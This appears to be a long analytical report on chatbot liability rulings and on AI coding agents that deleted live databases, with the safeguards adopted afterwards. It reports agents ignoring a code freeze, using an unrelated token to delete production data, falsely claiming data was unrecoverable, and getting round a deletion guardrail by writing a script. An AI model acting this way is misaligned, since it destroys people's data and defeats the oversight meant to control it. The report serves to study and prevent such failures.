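On 14 February 2024, 15 months after the first request, the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were meant to be the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the reduced fare, but two addition errors in the decision made them about $20 too low.

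### What became of Air Canada's chatbot

The two studies that disagree about the airline's response seem to describe different moments. The tribunal's decision confirms that in February 2023 Air Canada's representative told Moffatt the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The claim that Air Canada suspended the chatbot comes from a year later, when reporters found no chatbot on the airline's website after the ruling. Air Canada had probably switched it off, but the airline did not confirm this or give a reason. It remains unclear whether Air Canada ever made the update.

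Whether an update would have passed the repeat test depends on how the chatbot worked, which Air Canada did not explain to the tribunal. The conversation took place before OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the bot may have given prewritten answers. If so, correcting the sentence about refunds would have fixed the error permanently. If a language model wrote the answer, a correction would have made the error less likely but could not have ruled it out.

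### A chatbot's promise in Hangzhou

A Chinese court reached a different result in a dispute over a general-purpose chatbot. Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, describe how a user asked the app about applying to a university in June 2025. The app described a campus that did not exist, and when he objected, it insisted that the campus was real. It then offered to pay him 100,000 yuan if its information was wrong. When he showed it the university's admissions information, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the company that had developed the app and ran it, asking for 9,999 yuan.

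The court dismissed the claim and neither side appealed. The ruling dates from December 2025 at the latest. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) cites a notice of 29 December 2025 in which the court announced that the judgment had already taken effect. The ruling became widely known in January 2026, and some accounts date it to that year, including one by the lawyer Ivy Liang, who places it in January.

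The court held that the app's promise did not bind the company. It reasoned that an AI system has no legal personality, so it can neither make its own promises nor act as the company's agent. The company had not used the app to announce an offer of compensation, and nothing suggested that it had agreed to be bound by whatever the app generated. The court also thought that people do not yet normally treat a chatbot's improvised offer as a commitment by the company, so the user could not reasonably rely on it.

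The court then considered whether the company was to blame for the false information about the campus. It classed the app as a service, not a product, and applied the ordinary rule that a company pays only if it was at fault. It did not apply strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for a defective product even if it was careful, partly because providers have limited ability to predict and control what such a system generates, and partly because strict liability might hold back the industry.

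Under this approach, providers must strictly screen out illegal content, prominently warn users that answers may be wrong, and use their industry's standard accuracy measures. The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat itself. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. The court found that these measures were reasonable care.

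The user also could not show any loss. He claimed that he had missed a chance to apply and spent money checking the facts because of the error, but he provided no evidence. The court found that the false answer had not affected his decisions.

The two cases differ less than their results suggest. Both tribunals rejected the idea that a chatbot is a legal person, and both asked whether the company had been careless. Air Canada's bot answered a question about the airline's own fares, and Moffatt could prove what those fares cost. The Hangzhou app, by contrast, answered a question about somebody else's campus, and its user could not prove any loss. The offer of 100,000 yuan is the closest parallel to Air Canada's refund, because it concerned what the company itself would pay. But Moffatt had more reason to believe the bot than the Hangzhou user did, since airlines do offer bereavement fares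 and a 90-day deadline is an ordinary condition.

They differ most over who should check the answers. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to verify a company's answer on its own website. A presiding judge at the Hangzhou court, commenting on the case alongside Song and Wu's report, wrote that the public should treat generative AI as an aid for drafting and searching and verify its answers with several sources.

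### California's bar on one defence

California has dealt with Air Canada's second argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm, so it covers deployers as well as developers. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

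The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis written while the bill was before the legislature, cites Air Canada as a company that had tried this defence, but acknowledges that there were no examples of it succeeding. The law is therefore a precaution, and its main effect is to spare claimants an argument they would probably have won.

Business groups opposed the bill because they feared it would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The enacted text addresses this by allowing evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether someone else shared the fault. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, accepted that the law would not make a claimant's case easier to prove.

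| Question | Air Canada | Hangzhou | California's AB 316 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company blame the AI system? | No | The AI has no legal personality, but its promise does not bind the company | No |
| What must the customer prove? | A careless false statement, reasonable reliance and a loss | Fault, a loss and a link between them | Whatever the claim already requires |
| Does a notice or link help the company? | The link did not | Notices counted as part of reasonable care | The statute does not mention them |
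| Who bore the loss? | The airline | The user, who proved none | Depends on the case |

If Moffatt's claim had arisen in California, AB 316 would have barred Air Canada from arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Air Canada could still have argued that Moffatt was partly at fault for not following the link. The statute would probably not have changed the result of the Hangzhou case, which the company won because it had taken reasonable care and the user had proved no loss.

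### What a disclaimer is worth in court

Companies sometimes keep a disclaimer mainly for its legal value, but these rulings give only limited support for doing so. A notice can show that the company took care and make it less reasonable for the customer to rely on the answer. In the Hangzhou case, the notices helped show that the company took care, but it had also used technical measures, and the user would have lost even without the notices because he had no proof of harm. The case therefore doesn't show that a disclaimer would defeat a claim by a customer who had lost money.

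Air Canada lost even though its chatbot linked directly to the correct policy, which was more useful to a customer than a general warning. A notice telling customers to verify the chatbot's answers would raise the same question of why they should have to check one part of a company's website against another. But Rivers did not have to consider such a notice, and a small-claims decision does not bind other courts, so a company with a clear warning in the chat might do better.

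The Hangzhou court also expected more than a standard notice. According to CTILS, questions that involve personal or property safety need a conspicuous warning at the right moment, and services in fields such as healthcare must meet higher technical standards. A line at the bottom of the page would not be enough in those cases, so providers have a legal reason to write specific, well-placed warnings, which users are more likely to notice.

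### What refunds repair

A refund doesn't change the chatbot, so it fails the repeat test, but it moves the loss from the customer to the company, as Replit's refund did after its agent deleted a live database. In the count of 1,060 AI incidents, only 6.1% led to compensation. A refund is also easier to judge than a promised improvement, because the customer knows whether the money arrived.

Refunds reach only the people who ask for them. Moffatt kept a screenshot, filled in the form, argued by email for months and then brought a claim without a lawyer. Another passenger who got the same answer might have accepted the first refusal, or never have applied after reading the correct policy. The tribunal could order payment only to Moffatt, and there is no sign that Air Canada looked for other passengers who got the same answer. Cursor's refund went to the customer whose complaint started the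 affair, not to everyone who believed the invented rule.

A refund is also enough only when money can repair the damage, as it can for an airline fare. Money would be less help to a tenant who lost an apartment because MyCity had misinformed the landlord, and a user whose agent has deleted irreplaceable records needs a backup rather than a refund.

Refunds can also cost a company less than a fix would, because some customers never claim them. The invented shop repays $1,200 of the $2,000 that its customers lose each month. If a reliable fix cost $1,500 a month to run, it would save customers more than it cost, but a shop that looked only at its own expenses would keep paying refunds.

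The shop could correct this by searching its chat records for the wrong answer and repaying everyone who had acted on it, without waiting for complaints. It would then bear the full $2,000 and have a reason to pay for the fix. Finding these customers requires records that link each conversation to a purchase, which a shop may not have if customers chat without logging in. Repaying them all would also cost the shop $800 a month more than waiting for complaints, which may be why companies wait.

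### Whether liability has led companies to build a boundary

The California committee argued that liability does more than repay victims, because the possibility of negligence claims gives companies a financial reason to invest in safety measures, testing and monitoring. This argument is standard in accident law and plausible for AI systems. But the committee gave no example of a company that put an enforced boundary on an AI system because of a claim, and none of the chatbot cases discussed here provides one.

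Air Canada promised to update its chatbot a year before it lost its case. If it then removed the bot because of the ruling, liability had an effect, but the airline got rid of the bot instead of limiting what it could do. The ruling also brought worldwide publicity, which could have led to the same decision. Cursor corrected its bot's claim within hours, although nobody had sued. Subscribers were cancelling publicly, and the company apologized, gave a refund and labelled its AI answers.

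The small size of the claims may explain part of this. An airline can pay many claims of $812.02 for less than it would cost to rebuild a customer-service system. Many customers with small losses will not sue, and the few who do recover only their own losses. A large group claim, or an agent that destroyed valuable business records, would give companies more reason to rebuild.

The legal standard also matters, because a company that is liable only if it was careless can protect itself by doing what careful companies usually do. In Hangzhou that meant prominent notices and retrieval, which makes errors rarer but still lets the model misstate the documents it has been given. Liang advises AI providers to keep records that would help them in court, including incident logs and past versions of their on-screen warnings. That is sensible legal advice, but a company could follow it without changing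 what its chatbot can tell a customer.

Companies may have set boundaries that outsiders can't see. They seldom announce technical changes and may settle claims privately, and AB 316 has been in force only since the start of 2026.

Chinese law treats illegal content more strictly than inaccurate content. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explained in a comment published with Song and Wu's report that a provider is at fault as soon as its system generates material the law prohibits, however careful it was. A disclaimer is no defence, so the provider has a strong reason to filter out such material before anyone sees it. For a wrong answer about a campus or a refund, the provider only has to show that it made a reasonable effort.

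## Separating test environments from live data

A refund cannot restore records that an agent has deleted. The company that runs the agent needs a backup and a way to keep the agent from reaching live data again. Software teams have long protected live data by running two versions of a system. The production environment is the live system with real data, and the development environment is a separate copy where people try out changes. Many teams also have a staging environment, where they test changes under realistic conditions before releasing them.

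An agent confined to a development copy of the data can delete everything in it without affecting customers. In most of the incidents below, the agent was supposed to be working on a copy or something disposable, but it could still reach the live data through a shared database, a stray password, a control file or a set of folder links.

### Replit's single database

Replit lets people build apps by describing them to an AI agent, which writes the code. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using it to build an app. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and, by SaaStr's account, gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing the code, and after nine days it deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

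The agent then falsely claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that no rollback was possible, but Lemkin recovered the data. The Stack (2025) pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that undid database changes. It also doubted that a project only days old counted as "production", and noted that Lemkin had not published his full prompts. So the details come mostly from Lemkin. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent doing development work had deleted live data, and wrote that this "should never be possible".

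Every command the agent ran while building the app acted on live records, because each Replit app had a single database for both the person building it and the people using it. Lemkin's team had not realised this. The only safeguard was the code freeze, which was just an instruction to the agent.

Masad announced most of Replit's responses in a post on 20 July.

| Response | In July 2025 | Since then |
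|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | Rollout began, in beta for new apps | Standard for apps on Replit's current infrastructure |
| Staging | "In the works" | Users can create a temporary copy of the live system before publishing |
| One-click restore | Already available | Replit extended it to the whole state of a project |
| Planning-only mode | In development | Released as Plan Mode |
| Better documentation for the agent | Added within days, according to SaaStr | Replit lists it among its safety features |
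| Refund | Promised to Lemkin | Amount unclear |

Of Replit's responses, only separating the test and live databases would have prevented the deletion. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported the beta of this change the same month. The restore function undoes a deletion, and the refund compensated one customer. NDTV (2025) reported the refund and Masad's promise of a postmortem.

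Replit introduced the planning mode in response to the broken code freeze. Its announcement, reproduced by Pulse Augur, describes the mode as a space for discussing and outlining tasks without changing the code. Tom's Hardware expected code freezes to hold from then on. SaaStr doubted it, with good reason, because the mode protects the code only while it is switched on. A user who tells the agent in its normal mode to stop making changes is still relying on the agent to obey.

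Better documentation makes the agent more likely to tell users correctly whether lost data can be recovered, but the agent could still get it wrong. Lemkin believed the agent and nearly gave up on data he could have restored. A restore button that users can find themselves is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the agent's answer.

### How separation works

Replit's current documentation describes an arrangement with four parts:

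1. **Two databases.** The development database holds the data used for building and testing, and the production database holds the live app's data. They normally have the same tables but not the same contents.
2. **Different credentials.** Each environment has its own connection string, a line of text containing a database's address and password. On Replit both environments store theirs under the name DATABASE_URL, but with different values. The agent's sessions receive the development value and the published app receives the production value.
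3. **A deliberate act to copy changes across.** If the agent adds a column to a table, it adds it only in development. The live database changes when the user publishes the app. Replit's software flags any change that could remove data and applies the changes after the user approves them.
4. **Read-only access to live data.** An agent may need to see real records to find a fault. Replit lets it query a read replica, a copy of the production database that stays up to date but accepts no changes.

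With separate databases, the commands that Replit's agent ran in July 2025 would have emptied a test database. The agent could still ignore a freeze without the user knowing, but the live records would survive. This protection covers deletions that the agent carries out directly. Outsiders cannot inspect how Replit enforces the separation, but users can check which database an app uses by comparing its connection strings.

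A read replica does not keep live data private, because an agent that can read customers' addresses can copy them into a test table or repeat them in a chat.

The third part is the weakest, because publishing is meant to move changes from development to production. Suppose an agent tidying up an app removes a column of phone numbers, a change to the database's structure that engineers call a migration. The column holds only three made-up numbers in development, so nothing seems to be lost, but when the user approves the update, 5,000 real numbers disappear from production.

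Even renaming a column can delete data. If the agent changes "phone" to "telephone", software that compares the structures of the test and live databases may find one column missing and a new, empty one in its place. Replit's documentation tells users to confirm the rename when they publish, or the data will be lost. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that the company chose a deterministic migration tool, which follows fixed rules. This removes the risk that a model will improvise the migration, but the tool will still carry out a mistaken deletion.

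As a further safeguard, Replit lets the user test the migration on a temporary copy of the live system, but the user has to create the copy and notice what is missing. So a person has to catch a deletion that would reach production through publishing, but not one that the agent attempts directly.

### Replit apps outside the protection

Replit promised in its 2025 launch announcement that existing apps would move to separate databases without any action by their owners. Its current documentation still lists several exceptions.

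**Older apps.** Until 4 December 2025, Replit's development databases ran on Neon, an outside database service. According to Replit's guide to these apps, the owner of an app that still uses Neon has to create the separate production database while publishing. Replit is moving each older database to its own infrastructure when somebody opens the app in the editor. If there is a problem, Replit skips the move and tries again the next time.

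Replit's guarantee covers the production database it manages, but an app can also use a database from another company, such as Supabase. The owner then stores the connection string among the app's "Secrets", which the agent can check. The permissions attached to that string presumably determine what the agent could do to the outside database.

Under the Neon system, copying an app also copied its connection string, so the original and the copy shared one database. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, which removed the danger of sharing but may have cut some published apps off from their data.

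Users can also reconnect the two environments themselves by pasting the production connection string into a chat with the agent or into the app's code, which gives the agent a way to reach live data. Replit warns users not to paste the string into a chat.

Users still report trouble with their databases on Replit's forum. In *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, a user recalls trying to set up separate Neon databases for development and production when the agent deleted the existing database. The user recovered it and abandoned the attempt. So moving to separate environments can itself be dangerous if the agent does it. In *Is Replit really reliable for production use?*, another user complains that work for a client can disappear because of a failed rollback or backup. Neither post describes an agent deleting a production database that Replit managed separately, but two undated complaints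 cannot show that this has never happened.

### PocketOS and the stray token

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. A Cursor agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database while doing a routine job in its staging environment. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Unlike Replit's users in 2025, PocketOS had separated its staging and live environments.

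In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how an AI agent ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage disk that holds a database. To do this it needed a token, which it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses at Railway, the company that hosted its systems, but the token gave access to everything in PocketOS's Railway account.

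The agent sent one command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give it instructions. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the live volume and its backups in nine seconds.

Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of why it acted is not reliable, but this one would fit the events. Neither Cursor's built-in rules nor PocketOS's project rules had stopped the deletion. Crane wrote that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

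The deletion happened on a Friday. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping clients rebuild the missing records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway then recovered the data. Crane announced this on 27 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. Railway also says the customer got everything back.

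### What Railway, Cursor and PocketOS changed

Railway made the clearest changes, although it did not supply the agent. Mahmoud Abdelwahab described them for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

| Weakness | Before the incident | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a volume through the API | Took effect at once, with no undo | Reversible for 48 hours |
| The volume's backups | Deleted with it, or at least no longer visible to the customer | Railway delays their deletion too |
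| Tokens that open a whole account | Easy to create without realising it | Still available; Railway promised to make the choice clearer |

Railway's website had already given users 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but the agent used the API, which had no delay. Agents often send commands by routes other than a website, where safeguards built only into the website don't apply.

Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site in case of fire or hardware failure. Crane did not know about these when he wrote his post, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. He had relied on the backups that customers can see, and Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deleted those too.

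The two accounts also differ on whether Railway let users limit a token's access. Crane wrote that it did not. Abdelwahab listed tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but admitted that the process for creating a token did not make these options obvious. A token limited to staging should not have worked on the live volume.

The loss is now much less likely to be permanent, but Abdelwahab's conclusion that the problem "can't happen moving forward" is too strong. If an agent found the same token and sent the same command today, Railway would still accept it, and the customer's service would presumably go down until somebody reversed the deletion. Crane had also asked for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent by text message, but Railway's announcement did not include one.

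The delay also protects against only some kinds of damage. If an agent empties the tables inside a database, the volume stays in place, so there is no deleted volume to restore. In *Incident Report* (June 2026), the Railway customer murphycrews complained that Railway's own built-in agent had misdiagnosed a fault, created a new storage area, overwritten the customer's credentials and deployed the result without asking. Railway had written weeks earlier that its agent held destructive operations for the user to review. This is one customer's account, but if it is right, either the review step failed or Railway's software did not treat overwriting a credential as destructive.

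An earlier complaint, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* by johanstivenrengifo, describes a request for Railway's agent to analyse a connection error. The agent deleted a database and its disk, then set up an empty replacement. The disk held about 400 MB of backups of a production database. The 48-hour delay is well suited to a case like this, provided the customer notices in time.

Cursor's response is less clear. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery. Crane wrote that Cursor advertised guardrails to stop commands that could destroy a production environment. He also cited a December 2025 incident in which Cursor's agent deleted files after a user had told it not to run anything. A member of Cursor's team had acknowledged "a critical bug" in how Plan Mode enforced its limits. Replit's mode of the same name is a different product,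 but any planning mode can fail if the software enforcing its limits has a bug.

Crane published his account before the recovery. In it, he described PocketOS's emergency measures: the old backup, the manual reconstruction and a call to lawyers. He asked suppliers to change their products but announced no change to PocketOS's own environments, though he wrote that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. PocketOS could have reduced the risk without waiting for Railway by deleting the token and keeping a backup with another company. In the thread that sungkhum started with *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, at least one Railway customer reported adding a separate backup after reading Crane's post.

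### A user who rebuilt his own setup

Two months before the PocketOS deletion, Alexey Grigorev lost the live system behind DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering. Its database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. Grigorev blamed himself and published a detailed list of what he changed.

He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers and databases in the cloud. Terraform keeps a state file, a list of everything it manages, and its "destroy" command deletes everything on the list. As Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, several small decisions combined to cause the loss:

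- To save $5 to $10 a month, he added a new website to the infrastructure that already ran the courses. Claude had advised him to keep them apart.
- He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform found no list, treated the existing system as missing and started to build a second one.
- He stopped it and told the agent to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied over an archive that contained the old state file.
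- The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the short list of duplicates with the list for the live system. It then proposed using "destroy" as a simpler way to clean up, and Grigorev did not object.

The command deleted the database, the servers, the network and the automatic snapshots, which were nightly copies made by Amazon's cloud service. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which raised his bill by about 10%, and Amazon's staff found a copy that he couldn't see. They restored the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion.

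Grigorev had separate development and production databases, but he told Rootly in an interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that he managed both from the same state file, so a single command could remove everything. Separating databases does not protect them from an agent that controls the tool managing both.

Some of his changes make another deletion less likely. He switched on deletion protection in Terraform and in Amazon's settings, moved the state file to shared storage so that it no longer depends on one laptop, and gave the new website its own Terraform project. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, and now reviews each plan and runs it himself.

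Other changes ensure that Grigorev can recover. He exports backups to storage that neither the database nor Terraform controls. Every night, a program restores the latest automatic backup as a new database and runs a simple query to confirm that it works. It then stops the database without deleting it, so he pays for storage but not computing. If the live database fails, he can switch to this copy.

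The nightly restore is the most useful idea on the list. Before the incident, Grigorev assumed he had backups but had never fully tested restoring one. Now he would find out about a broken backup the next morning, before he needed it.

He has deliberately kept development and production in the same Amazon account, despite the risk, because separate accounts would mean more work than he wants to take on alone. He acknowledges that deletion protection can be switched off from the command line, so an agent with enough access could remove it and then delete the database. He keeps independent backups in case that happens.

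Grigorev also argues against relying on lists of forbidden commands. He recalls a post about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a guardrail stopped the agent from deleting files with the usual command, so it wrote a short program to delete them. The story is secondhand, but he concludes from it that, for anything serious, an agent should have no access to production.

### Test copies that lead back to live data

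A test copy can still contain links to live files. In September 2026, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer asked Claude Code to repair some software using copies of the files and to leave the originals alone. One test copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to folders elsewhere, in this case to the live files. When the agent cleared out the test copy, the deletion followed the junctions and removed 48,218 live files in under two minutes.

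It also destroyed the file contents stored in the project's version history, which was on the same computer. The history could still list thousands of file names. Reddit users told the developer he should have kept a second copy on an outside service such as GitHub. That would have saved whatever he had uploaded, but the test copy would still have led to the live files.

Prisma, which makes database tools, describes a case in which an agent asked to change one field deleted 87 tables. The project's settings file pointed to the production database, and the tool did not check for this. Prisma says its warnings failed to stop agents because the error message named the option for ignoring them, and an agent trying to finish its task would use that option. Prisma has since stopped its tool from offering to reset the database in such situations.

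A deployer can look for these links before an agent starts work. One simple check is to use the agent's own credentials inside the test environment to try to change a harmless record in production. If the change succeeds, the two environments are not separate. The deployer should also search the disk for other credentials, because PocketOS's agent used one that nobody had given it for the job.

### Preventing a deletion and undoing one

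Keeping test environments separate prevents a deletion from reaching live data, while a backup or a delay only makes the deletion reversible. How much of the damage can be undone depends on practical details.

Recovery periods help only if someone notices the deletion in time. Railway gives customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, and Replit gives them seven days to ask its support staff to recover a removed database. If an agent deletes a Railway volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the window closes at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. Crane noticed within minutes because his customers depended on the database, but a company might not notice in time if it lost an archive that it opens once a month.

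The backup also has to survive whatever destroyed the original. PocketOS's visible backups and DataTalks.Club's snapshots both disappeared along with their databases, and both companies recovered from copies they hadn't known their cloud hosts had. Companies could avoid depending on luck by keeping a copy under a separate account, with a password the agent can't find.

Even a good backup lacks any data added after it was made. Amazon made Grigorev's snapshots at 2 a.m., and the deletion happened at about 11 p.m. If Amazon recovered that day's snapshot, it did not include anything students had submitted in the 21 hours in between. More frequent backups would narrow the gap at some extra cost.

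Restoring data also takes time, during which the service may be down. DataTalks.Club was offline for a day. PocketOS's clients had to serve customers for about three days using records that were months old. Recovering every row did not make up for that weekend's disruption, which separating test environments from live data might have prevented.

Backups can also fail. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Its sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* adds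 that TV4's programme director did not entirely rule out AI involvement.

Both sides agree that the files disappeared and the backup system failed. The raw footage survived, so the production team can re-edit the season, but that will take months. TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. Neither report mentions any change to the server or to who can delete files from it.

These limits are a reason to prefer separation, but not to rely on it alone. A publishing step can carry a deletion into production even when the agent has no direct access, and a person can delete live data by running the wrong command. Backups protect against both. For someone working alone, as Grigorev does, a tested backup outside the agent's reach may be the better first purchase because it is cheap and protects against his own mistakes too. A company whose customers need its records every hour can't wait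 a day for a restore, so it has more reason to pay for full separation as well.

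## Narrowing permissions and requiring human approval

Some agents need access to live systems to do their work. A support agent has to look up real orders, and an engineer may want an agent to repair a server that customers are using. The deployer can still limit what such an agent can do, or require a person's approval before it acts.

### Four ways to narrow a system

Suppose a furniture shop has an AI agent that answers customers, looks up orders and issues refunds, and the agent has been refunding people who were not entitled to the money. The shop could rewrite the prompt, but the model might not follow the new instructions. These four changes add safeguards outside the model.

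| Change | What refuses the action | What the model can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the refund tool | The program that runs the agent | Promise a refund in words, or find another route to the payment system |
| Scope the credential so that it can read orders but not pay | The payment company's system | Use a different credential, if it finds one |
| List the permitted commands | The program that checks each command before running it | Use a permitted command harmfully |
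| Let fixed rules decide who gets a refund | The shop's own code | Pick the wrong order, or misreport the decision |

Removing a tool works only if no other tool does the same job. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that had harmed or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. In 77 of them, limits on the agent's built-in file tools did not cover the shell, the text interface through which an agent can run almost any program.

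Limiting a credential's permissions blocks more routes at once, because the receiving system rejects a forbidden request however the agent sends it. This protection can fail if the agent can reach a credential with wider permissions, such as the token that PocketOS's agent found. Many coding agents don't need to find one, because they run with their user's own privileges.

A scope also can't separate good uses of a permission from bad ones. If the furniture shop's agent has to issue some refunds, its credential must allow refunds, including ones to the wrong person. A $200 cap per refund would limit the loss from each mistake but wouldn't prevent the mistake.

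Lists of forbidden commands can miss variants, as the "git push" rule does. Zhong and colleagues point out that a list meant to stop an agent deleting files would have to include the usual command, "rm", along with "unlink", an option of "find", Python's deletion function and countless others. Checks of this kind, which looked at a command's wording and missed its effect, contributed to 52 of the reports.

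With a list of permitted commands, the program refuses any command not on the list, so an oversight blocks the agent's work instead of allowing a deletion. Of the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared, Cursor was the only one that let users write permitted patterns for the shell but not forbidden ones. Broad entries weaken a permitted list. An entry for "python", for example, allows any Python program, including one that deletes files.

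The fourth change takes the decision away from the model. The shop's agent works out which order the customer means and passes the order number to ordinary code. The code checks that the customer bought the item within 30 days and hasn't already had a refund, then refunds the price on record. The model can't change the refund amount, however persuasive the customer is. Replit made this kind of change when it gave database migrations to a tool that follows fixed rules. New York narrowed the subjects its chatbot covers, which would also count if separate software enforced the limit.

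A fixed rule in the code rejects a refund for a sofa that arrives damaged on day 31, even though a sensible employee would have given one, so the shop needs someone to handle exceptions. If the model, rather than the code, writes the reply, a customer may read that the money is on its way when it isn't.

### The Kiro incident at Amazon

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and its own engineers use. In December 2025, an interruption in one region in mainland China affected AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, what they are spending. In February 2026, the Financial Times linked the interruption to Kiro, and Amazon published a rebuttal the next day.

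The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

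Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The fault was in a role, a set of permissions that a person or program takes on, and Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It called the event extremely limited and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

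If Kiro asks for approval by default, somebody either approved the deletion or had let the agent work without asking. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests the second. Amazon has not confirmed either version, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that the company's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

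Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about where a second incident took place. The newspaper linked it to another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Neither account is disinterested or easy to check. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and Amazon sells Kiro to the customers who were reading about it. But in both accounts, the permissions in use allowed more than they should have, which is the important point for a repair.

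After the incident, Amazon added what it called "numerous safeguards". It named one, mandatory peer review for production access, and The Decoder also reported staff training.

### Denying that the AI was at fault

Amazon's denial is compatible with its fix, because if a role allowed too much, a check on production access makes sense whether a person or an AI is using the role. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not". A legal commentary on Mondaq made a similar argument about PocketOS, since a contractor with the same token could have done the same damage.

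The Decoder was more sceptical, saying that adding these measures only after the incidents was hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim of simple user error. But a company can add a safeguard after a worker's mistake without conceding that its tool was defective. The review suggests only that Amazon thought access to production had been too easy, and Amazon had already said nearly as much in its own statement.

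The cause Amazon names still matters because it affects how much the company has to fix. If one engineer's role was wrong, Amazon can correct that role. But if agents inherit all of their users' permissions, the same problem exists for every engineer with wide access, and agents need narrower roles of their own. Amazon's statement doesn't mention such roles.

It also leaves open whether the peer review covers each change or only the granting of access. If it covers each change, a second engineer would see a plan to delete the environment before the agent carried it out, but stopping the deletion would still depend on that engineer's judgement. If it covers only access, an agent that inherits the access could still delete the environment without further review.

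In March 2026 Amazon denied that AI was to blame for another set of outages, and this time it announced no new review. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's retail website had suffered four serious incidents in a week, one of which locked shoppers out of the checkout for six hours. Internal documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. CNBC, cited by Fortune, reported that this reference was removed before the meeting about the outages.

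Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company said it had updated its internal guidance, and it denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. New guidance relies on engineers being more careful, so it fails the repeat test. Amazon also said its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have. That sounds like a missing limit, and the company said it had "addressed the issue" without explaining how.

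### What Anthropic changed in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user before every file change and shell command unless the user had exempted the action with an "allow" rule. Anthropic kept a log of times its agents had overstepped inside the company, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives three examples. Claude deleted branches of code from a shared repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted migrations on a production database.

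On 24 March 2026 the company introduced auto mode, in which software makes the permission decisions. The agent can read and search freely, and can edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the edits through version control. Almost everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions.

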